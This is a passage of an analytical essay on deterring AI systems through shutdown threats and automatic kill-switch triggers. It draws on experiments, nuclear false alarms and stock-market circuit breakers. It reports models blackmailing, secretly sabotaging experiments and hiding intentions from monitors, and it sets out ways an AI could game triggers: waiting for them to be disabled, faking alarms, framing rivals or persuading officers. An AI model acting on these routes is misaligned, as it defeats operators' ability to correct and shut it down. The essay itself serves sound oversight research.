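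The study also tested telling the models outright that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. This reduced Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour as much as a high audit probability did. It had part of that effect on R1 and almost none on Opus 4. For Sonnet 4, then, a high audit probability may have worked partly as a hint that it was being tested. That explanation does not fit Opus 4, which responded to the audit probability but barely to being told about the test.

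In another set of runs, the prompt included a warning that if the model misbehaved, either the engineering team would lose their jobs or the company would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their behaviour did not change consistently. If this holds more widely, an AI will not behave better merely because its shutdown would hurt hospital patients. It could still predict from that harm that nobody would shut it down.

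This experiment varied the chance of detection but left out the other part of q, the operators' willingness to punish. The models' response to detection is encouraging for deterrence, but they may have assumed that anyone who caught them would act.

A threat should also have no effect if the AI would suffer the same outcome anyway. Ivanov (2025), in *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, told seven models that they were under surveillance and would automatically fail a quiz if they cheated. No model could pass the quiz honestly, so automatic failure was no worse than the result of obeying. One model, o4-mini, tried to cheat in 23 of 25 runs, while four of the others tried at most once. A model that was only maximizing its score would always have cheated. Those that did not cheat were presumably following the instruction not to, and the threat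 probably had little effect on them.

### The dispute over punishing AI

The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) have argued for deterrence as a response to harm done by autonomous AI. Deterrence would only require an AI's choices to depend on the penalties it expects, and the audit study gives some reason to think that they can. The AI would not need to feel guilt or fear.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) is more sceptical. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared theories of crime with 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules, including the attack on Hugging Face. They found nothing that matched classical deterrence, which requires an offender to anticipate a sanction. This is weak evidence that threats don't work, because an AI deterred by a threat would not have caused an incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their record contains only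 violations that somebody noticed and disclosed.

Lemieux and Abouzeid have better support for their warning that training penalties, if they are the only sanction on AI, may teach evasion unless developers penalise one signal and monitor another. Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" when offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Lemieux and Abouzeid see a parallel in a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept misbehaving. Anthropic likewise found that exposing one model line's reasoning to grading pressure made that reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

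Unlike a training penalty, a shutdown threat is meant to change what an AI system chooses without altering the system itself. But repeated shutdowns could have an effect similar to training by selecting which systems remain. Suppose operators run 100 AI systems, of which 20 break rules openly, 20 break them covertly and 60 obey. Monitoring catches 90% of the open violators and 20% of the covert ones, or 55% of violators overall. If the operators shut down every system they catch, 2 open and 16 covert violators remain, and the same monitoring would catch only 28% of them. Copying the survivors to replace the lost systems would spread the covert behaviour. This selection can happen without any threat, and without the systems understanding it.

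So operators who punish the most visible violations may raise q for clumsy systems and lower it for careful ones. Detecting covert violations better would reduce this problem, as would investigating why a system misbehaved before copying related systems that were not shut down.

Some of the incidents also suggest that clear rules can replace a threat. In one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but treated its ability to get in as permission. When researchers reran the case with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, it attacked significantly less often. In another incident, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Lemieux and Abouzeid count this kind of stopping as a return to the permitted path. No one threatened either model with shutdown, so neither response depended on whether people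 would carry one out.

### Can models tell whether people will act?

Blackmail works only if the supervisor would rather cancel the shutdown than let the secret out, so models that used it in the tests were acting on a prediction that a person would back down. But the scenario made that outcome nearly explicit, and the models had little to lose if they were wrong.

In Lynch and colleagues' study, Gemini used more detailed predictions of how people would respond to decide how to sabotage an experiment and when to confess. In its written reasoning, it rejected cancelling the experiment openly because the team would notice and "would likely simply restart it", so it disabled the experiment secretly. In another run, after the project leader had caught it, it reasoned that a confession might set off an investigation long enough to stop the project. Another AI simulated the people in these scenarios,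 so we don't know whether real colleagues would have behaved as Gemini expected.

Models can predict ordinary human choices well. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment the team compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. But the experiments mostly recorded individuals making many small decisions, with thousands of examples of each kind for Centaur to learn from. AI systems have no examples of a government deciding whether to order a ruinous shutdown.

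Simulated nuclear crises come closer to a decision of that kind, although they tested whether AI models could predict each other, not people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 games. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next action before choosing its own. Payne scored the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 points, a threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

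These forecasts were accurate enough for the models to exploit a reluctant opponent. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its rivals in the games without a deadline (57% against 43%) but rarely used it, and it lost all four of its games against the other two models, which had correctly predicted that it would hold back. The view that the threat is empty predicts this result.

GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before losing to a nuclear strike. When the models underestimated an opponent, they did so by an average of 135 to 179 points.

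Operators who have tolerated small violations for years behave much like GPT-5.2 without a deadline. An AI that extrapolates from their record will expect them to tolerate the next violation, and it will usually be right. But operators also face a deadline when S is about to overtake L, and that is when they are most likely to surprise the AI by shutting it down. The AI then loses what it was trying to protect, and the humans incur S even though their threat was real all along.

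Threats did not work well in Payne's games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use. The few successes involved players who had already shown they would follow through. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. An AI that never concedes would be very hard to deter. But the models were playing leaders whose task was to win, and defeat had no consequences for the models themselves, so a model running a hospital might behave differently.

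Some evidence also suggests that models are poor at telling people apart. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not capture meaningful differences between the people they were dealing with. Models and methods have since improved, but an AI would need to tell people apart to judge whether a particular minister would order a ruinous shutdown.

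### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how damaging a shutdown would be for the people ordering it. A fairly simple experiment could do so. Researchers could give a model the job of scheduling hospital beds and a tempting way to break a rule. A notice would tell the model that monitoring will certainly catch any violation and that the policy is to shut down any system that commits one. In half the runs, a standby system could take over within ten minutes of a shutdown. In the other half, a shutdown would leave the hospitals without scheduling for three weeks. If the model predicts human reluctance and acts on it, it should break the rule more often in the runs without a standby system.

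Existing test designs cover related questions. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies the stakes of a scenario, how the environment responds to misuse of a tool, and whether the user is responsible. Its high-stakes scenarios make the agent's misconduct more damaging, whereas this experiment would make the punishment more damaging to the people imposing it. *AM-Bench* (2026) sorts tests of misaligned agents into three categories adapted from the study of fraud: perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning. Human reluctance would belong under opportunity, because it gives an agent reason to expect to escape punishment even if caught.

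A difference between the two halves would not be enough by itself, because raising S changes other things as well. A model that cares about patients might obey more carefully when its shutdown would hurt them. It might also think its work more important and, like Qwen, do more harm to protect it. Researchers could separate these effects by adding versions in which an automatic trigger carries out the shutdown and nobody can stop it. With invented rates of violation, the results might look like this:

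| | Standby takes over in ten minutes | No scheduling for three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators decide after a violation | 10% | 30% |
| Automatic trigger | 10% | 14% |

Violations rise by 20 points when operators decide whether to shut the model down, but by only 4 when they have no choice. The 16-point difference would be the effect of expected reluctance. If violations rose equally in both cases, the model would be responding to the importance of its work. If they rose in neither, the model might be failing to predict reluctance or obeying for reasons unrelated to threats.

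To tell those two apart, researchers could ask the model, in separate runs, how likely the operators are to carry out the shutdown. A model that puts the chance at 90% in both versions has not predicted the operators' reluctance. If it answers 90% and 15% but still obeys, it has predicted the reluctance without acting on it. Stated estimates may not match whatever drives the model's choices, so they could supplement the behavioural results but not replace them.

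The sample would have to be much larger than usual. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model. If 4 of 20 runs contain a violation, the true rate could be from about 8% to 42%. Suppose expected reluctance has a 10-point effect, with violations in 20% of runs in three versions and 30% in the fourth. Detecting that effect would take roughly 540 runs of each version, or about 2,200 in all.

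The violation also has to be one that models sometimes commit. Blackmail would no longer be suitable for testing recent Claude models, because their rate is already zero and a threat could not lower it. Interfering with an experiment and admitting it would be a better choice, since Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. A model that suspects a test may also assume that the hospitals are invented and that S is really zero, which would hide the effect.

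Finally, researchers could ask hospital managers and officials whether they would order the shutdown in the same scenario. If 40% said they would and the model had predicted 5%, its operators could improve deterrence just by showing it the results. If the figures were reversed, the operators would do better to keep the results out of its training data.

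## How much risk of accidental shutdown is credibility worth?

An automatic trigger prevents operators from backing down after a violation, but it also prevents them from catching a false alarm. An accidental shutdown causes the same loss S that made them reluctant to carry out the threat, so people who agree that a threat without a trigger is weak can still disagree about whether adding one improves it.

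### Always and never

Nuclear command has an "always/never dilemma", which the political scientist Peter Feaver described to senators in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, or an enemy may hope to disable them by striking first. They must also never go off by accident or be used without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. If field commanders hold launch authority in advance, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused officer is more likely to fire without orders. A coded lock prevents a thief from using a warhead, but it also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code.

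A shutdown trigger should likewise always work when the AI crosses the line and never work otherwise. Each person who has to confirm an alarm makes a mistaken shutdown less likely and gives a justified one another place to stop. Suppose each official turns down 90% of false alarms, but also blocks some genuine ones out of doubt or reluctance:

| Officials who must all approve | False alarms that end in a shutdown | Violations that do, if each official blocks 20% | Violations that do, if each official blocks 50% |
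| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 64% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 51% | 12.5% |

The last column is probably closer to the truth when a shutdown would be ruinous. If monitoring catches 80% of violations, three such officials bring q down to 10%. That is right at the threshold for an AI with nine times as much to lose as to gain, and a fourth official would make the threat useless against it. (The figures assume that the officials judge independently. Three people who defer to whoever speaks first provide little more than one check.)

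Choosing where to draw the line involves the same trade-off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials are unlikely to believe mistakenly that ten people have died, so the second test should produce few false alarms. But deaths that have already happened no longer count towards L, and an AI could keep each violation just below the limit.

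Operators could arm the trigger only in a crisis, as Soviet leaders would have done with Perimeter, but arming it early in the crisis would still risk an accidental shutdown. Odd readings are most likely then, because engineers will be changing and testing systems. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, describes a similar risk with nuclear weapons, arguing that states endanger stability if they let lower-level commanders use them early in a crisis.

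### When a trigger is worth having

Suppose that without a trigger, violations occur with a yearly chance a, and the operators tolerate each one at a cost of L. With a trigger the chance falls to b, but every violation now leads to a shutdown, at a cost of S. False alarms add another f shutdowns a year. The average yearly loss is aL without the trigger and (b + f)S with it, so the trigger pays when

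f < (aL − bS) / S

If a is 2%, b is 0.2%, L is 100 and S is 20, the trigger is worth having as long as the chance of a false alarm stays below 9.8% a year, or about one a decade. If S is 80, the limit falls to 2.3% a year, or one every 43 years.

In both cases S is smaller than L, so the trigger only guards against hesitation. The limits are tighter when S is larger than L, which is also when operators have more reason to hesitate. If S is 200, the limit is 0.8%, or one false alarm in 125 years. If S is 1,000, even a trigger that never gave a false alarm would bring no net benefit, because the few violations it failed to deter would lead to as much loss as all the violations expected without it.

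These limits are hard to meet. If a trigger checks a million of the AI's actions each day, a limit of 2.3% a year allows one mistake in about 16 billion checks. The operators would need about 130 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that they were below the limit. They could collect that experience in one year by running disconnected triggers on 130 systems, but a single bad software update could make all 130 fail at once.

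The largest uncertainty is a, the chance of a violation without the trigger. With S at 80, someone who estimates a at 20% instead of 2% should accept a false shutdown every four years. Someone who thinks the AI would behave without the trigger should accept none, because the trigger prevents nothing. Much of the disagreement about triggers may therefore be about how likely AI is to misbehave, which better engineering won't settle.

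The model also treats b as fixed, although false alarms weaken deterrence by raising r, the AI's chance of being shut down even if it behaves. It includes only average losses, but a country might reasonably refuse a small chance of several days without hospitals or payments, even if accepting that chance were slightly better on average.

### Firing on only some alarms

A trigger can deter without firing every time. Suppose the AI is deterred once the chance of shutdown reaches its threshold of 10%, and the trigger detects 80% of violations. If each alarm has a random one-in-five chance of shutting the AI down, then q, the chance that a violation leads to shutdown, is 16%. That is enough to deter the AI, and four in five false alarms cause no shutdown.

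In the model, if S is 80 and violations stay at 0.2% a year, operators could then accept false alarms at about 11% a year instead of 2.3%. Even if S were 1,000, a trigger of this kind would be worthwhile as long as false alarms stayed below about 0.8% a year. The benefit is smaller against an AI with more to gain. If its threshold were 50%, the trigger would have to fire on more than 62.5% of alarms and would prevent fewer than two in five false shutdowns.

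Random shutdown also works fairly well against an AI that commits a series of small violations. If each of ten violations carries a 16% chance of shutdown, the AI has only a 17% chance of getting through all ten. Human operators in the same position became less willing to act with each violation.

But repeated draws are dangerous when the alarms are false. A faulty sensor that raises five alarms in an afternoon has a 67% chance of causing a shutdown. Operators could allow only one draw for each incident, but an AI that survived the draw could then misbehave without risking shutdown until they declared the incident over.

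The AI must believe the stated odds and be unable to predict the draw, and the operators must be unable to redraw when they dislike the result. The operators would also have to defend the arrangement in public. It would be hard to tell a patient's family that the hospital's systems went down because of a random number, and just as hard to explain why a real violation went unpunished.

### Nuclear false alarms

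On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack. One was NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Missile launch crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, saw no missiles and cancelled the alert, as Geoffrey Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

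Forden attributes the warning to a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, saying that software simulating an attack had passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

In 1980 another fault caused false alerts at NORAD. Its computer sent routine messages that normally reported zero missiles, and a failed 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June the screens showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Ending the alert took about half an hour, although the satellites and radars had shown nothing unusual. The error returned three days later while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that "another, unrelated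 malfunction" might someday produce another false alert, and said people would have to catch it.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for several missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not pass the alert to his superiors because, he later explained, nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

The American record gives a rough idea of f for a complicated warning system. NORAD began linking its sensors in 1972, and the National Security Archive counts four false warnings in 1979 and 1980, including a brief one on 28 May. Even if those were the only ones since 1972, a trigger wired to the screens would have fired about once every two years. That rate is several times the highest the model allows. Three of the four warnings came within ten days, so one undiscovered fault can produce a run of false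 alarms.

The people involved judged correctly each time, but this is limited evidence for human checks, because if they had judged wrongly, there might be nobody left to study the record. Their cases were also fairly easy. According to the Archive's summary of his criticism, Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been jumpier if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles in 1983 if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches.

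Petrov could also compare the warning with a widely shared idea of how a nuclear war would begin. Operators have no such idea of how an AI would begin to misbehave, and five unusual payments could well be the start of something serious. But operators can take their time inspecting their own system's logs, while the officers of 1979 had only minutes and were watching another country's missiles.

Responding to a false alarm can also alarm the other side. After the false warnings of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert. A Pentagon official could offer only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. If operators respond to a false alarm by moving hospitals to a standby system, the AI may conclude that they are about to shut it down whatever it does.

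### China's circuit breaker

A stock-market circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far. China introduced one on 1 January 2016. A 5% change in the main share index stopped the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 7% change stopped it for the day. On 4 January the index reached the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both limits by 9:58 a.m., within half an hour of the market opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism from the next day.

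Prices really had fallen, so these were not false alarms, but the trigger may have helped to push prices down. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second trading in share-index futures. As the index approached the limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but the general chance of a fall and ordinary volatility changed little. They found no such link in the preceding weeks, when there was no circuit breaker.

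Jian and colleagues note that earlier studies of other markets disagree about whether the effect exists. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find it in both a mathematical model and trading data. In their model, volatility rises sharply as the limit approaches. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and added to its volatility. The regulator was more cautious, and its spokesman told reporters that the mechanism was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

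Banks and hospitals could behave like those investors. If they learned that a national AI was close to its shutdown limit, they might all start moving their data and payments elsewhere, and a monitor could mistake the sudden traffic for misconduct by the AI.

The AI's incentives also change near a limit. Suppose the trigger fires after three alerts in a month, and the AI has had two innocent ones. If it sees a 60% chance of a third by accident, r is 60%, and its threshold rises from 10% to 64%. It then has less reason to behave just when its operators are most worried. A limit that depends on one forbidden act, such as using a stolen account, avoids this problem because innocent alerts do not count towards it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests a comparable fix for markets by showing that tying a halt to volatility instead of a price level reduces the pull towards the limit.

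### Setting off the trigger on purpose

False alarms in the model are accidental, but people could also cause them deliberately. If a trigger can turn off a country's payments, a hostile state might set it off to cause disruption, or a rival company might do so to win customers. The incentive grows with S. Suppose faking a violation costs an attacker 5, and the attacker values the disruption at a tenth of S. The attack is then worthwhile if S is 80 but not if S is 20. So the false-alarm rate f may rise with S, while the rate operators can tolerate falls.

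The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that compulsory kill switches would be more dangerous than the disasters they are meant to stop. The danger depends heavily on the design. An attacker can do little with a switch that suspends one account. Some proposed switches are particularly open to misuse because they stop an AI agent through the web pages and other material it reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) points out that anyone who controls that material can deploy such a switch.

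The AI could also set off the trigger itself, for example to get operators to disable it. If they disable the trigger after two false alarms and restart the AI within an hour each time, the AI loses at most two hours of work and is permanently free of the threat. It could also set off the trigger to frame another system that is competing with it for the same chips.

An AI with little to lose from a shutdown, perhaps because its work is nearly finished, could use the trigger for blackmail. It can threaten to cross the line unless the operators give it what it wants, and the trigger guarantees that they will incur S if it carries out the threat. Without a trigger, they could tolerate the violation and lose L.

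*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* warns that a system designed to seek its own shutdown might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Operators would then lose the service and still face the danger.

### Why people disable triggers

A trigger that deters violations well will still seem to do little except cause false shutdowns, because people remember the day the payments stopped but can't see the violations that were deterred. With f at 2.3% and b at 0.2%, false shutdowns outnumber justified ones by more than eleven to one.

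*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), which covers automated emergency systems, warns that needless shutdowns erode trust over time, but it rates missed emergencies as more dangerous than false ones. That ranking is sensible for a factory, where a needless stop may lose a day's output. The ranking reverses when S is larger than L, because a false alarm causes a loss of S and a missed violation causes a loss of only L.

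China's regulator suspended its stock-market circuit breaker after four trading days. Suppose AI operators are more patient and disable a shutdown trigger after its second false shutdown. With one false alarm every ten years on average, the chance that they disable it within a decade is about one in four. At NORAD's rate of one every two years, the chance is 96%, so an AI that plans for the long term could wait for the operators to disable the trigger.

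People further down may secretly weaken the trigger. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in nuclear command, in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find work-arounds that their leaders may not know about. After one false shutdown, a hospital might quietly arrange a second connection to the AI. When a justified shutdown came, the operators would believe the system was off while part of it kept running.

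If the AI didn't know that people had disabled the trigger, it would still be deterred. But an AI that manages payments and hospital networks is well placed to find out.

### Independent sensors

The officers of 1979 and 1980 could reject the warnings because the radars and satellites did not depend on the faulty computers. Forden reports that after 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added satellites in a different orbit so that at least one would always have a view free from the glare. He also credits Russia's satellites with providing reassurance in January 1995, when radar technicians thought a Norwegian research rocket resembled an American missile.

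Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but also misses more violations. A third sensor can improve both figures. Suppose each sensor misreads 1% of harmless events and detects 80% of violations, and the sensors make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for shutting down | Harmless events that cause a shutdown | Violations that do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 80% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 64% |
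| Either of two sensors | 2% | 96% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 90% |

The last rule is better than a single sensor on both counts, so it is one of the few ways to improve "always" and "never" together. The improvement depends almost entirely on the sensors making errors independently. If a tenth of each sensor's misreadings had a cause that affected all three, the rate of false shutdowns would be at least 0.1%, more than three times the figure in the table.

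Three copies of the same monitoring model would share most of their mistakes, so an AI that had learned to fool one could also fool the others. A bank's ledger, the meters at a power station and an access log on separate hardware would make a better set, particularly if the AI could not write to any of them.

### Short delays

Feaver thinks the best reforms to nuclear command are those that give leaders more time to decide, provided the weapons stay usable. Even a few minutes can matter for an automatic trigger. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. If one message in a thousand went missing, the chips would shut down more than once a day. If they waited for three missing messages in a row, they would shut down by accident about once in 1,900 years. A cut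 cable would still cause an accidental shutdown, because it would block every message.

A delay can also give a person time to cancel the shutdown. Suppose the trigger waits ten minutes and fires unless the duty officer stops it. The officer stops it for 90% of false alarms and, out of reluctance, for 80% of genuine ones. With 80% detection, q is 16%, the same as for the trigger that fired on one alarm in five. But only 10% of false alarms cause a shutdown, compared with 20% under the random draw. Even a very reluctant officer does better than a random draw if they have some ability to tell false alarms from genuine ones.

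The random draw still has one advantage, which is that the AI cannot change the result by persuasion. The AI might persuade the officer to stop every genuine shutdown, which would make q zero. A delay is also useless against harm that the AI can do in ten minutes, and it may warn the AI that a shutdown is coming.

### Staged shutdown

The model gives a strong reason to automate small steps and leave large ones to people. If automatically suspending the AI's spending authority causes a loss of 2 and deters as well as a full shutdown, the limit on false alarms rises to 99.8% a year. Operators could tolerate about one mistaken suspension a year, compared with one false shutdown every 43 years when S was 80.

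Options for a partial shutdown have to be built in advance. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so an order aimed at some users shut the models down almost everywhere.

The stages also need enough space between them. Fortune reported that analysts thought China's two limits were too close together, and the few minutes of trading between them left investors little time to learn anything new. If an AI loses its spending authority and the next stage follows five minutes later, nobody will have had time to find out whether the first alarm was real.

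A narrow stage that stops only one model may also leave a dangerous process running, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the process may involve several systems and organisations. Another option is to put breakers on infrastructure instead of the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes these among its emergency measures because AI systems may cause cascading failures in markets, power grids and supply chains. A breaker that isolates one region's grid limits the damage from an AI's mistakes, an attack or a false shutdown of the AI.

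### Quick restart

After a false alarm, operators have no reason to leave the system off. Suppose a justified shutdown causes a loss of 80, but a false one causes a loss of only 8 because operators restart the AI within the hour. The limit on the risk of a false alarm then rises from 2.3% to 23% a year.

How much harm a restart prevents depends on when the damage occurs. If hospitals can manage for an hour and struggle only on the second day, a restart prevents nearly all the harm, but if the grid loses its balance in the first minute, most of it is already done. A fast trigger commits operators most firmly when the damage comes early, which is also when an accidental shutdown is hardest to undo.

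Somebody also has to decide whether an alarm was false. Operators who are losing money every minute will be tempted to call every alarm false, and the AI will expect them to. They could give the decision to a body that does not bear the cost of the shutdown and that sees the raw sensor data before it hears from them. That body would need staff on duty at all hours so that the system can restart quickly after a false alarm.
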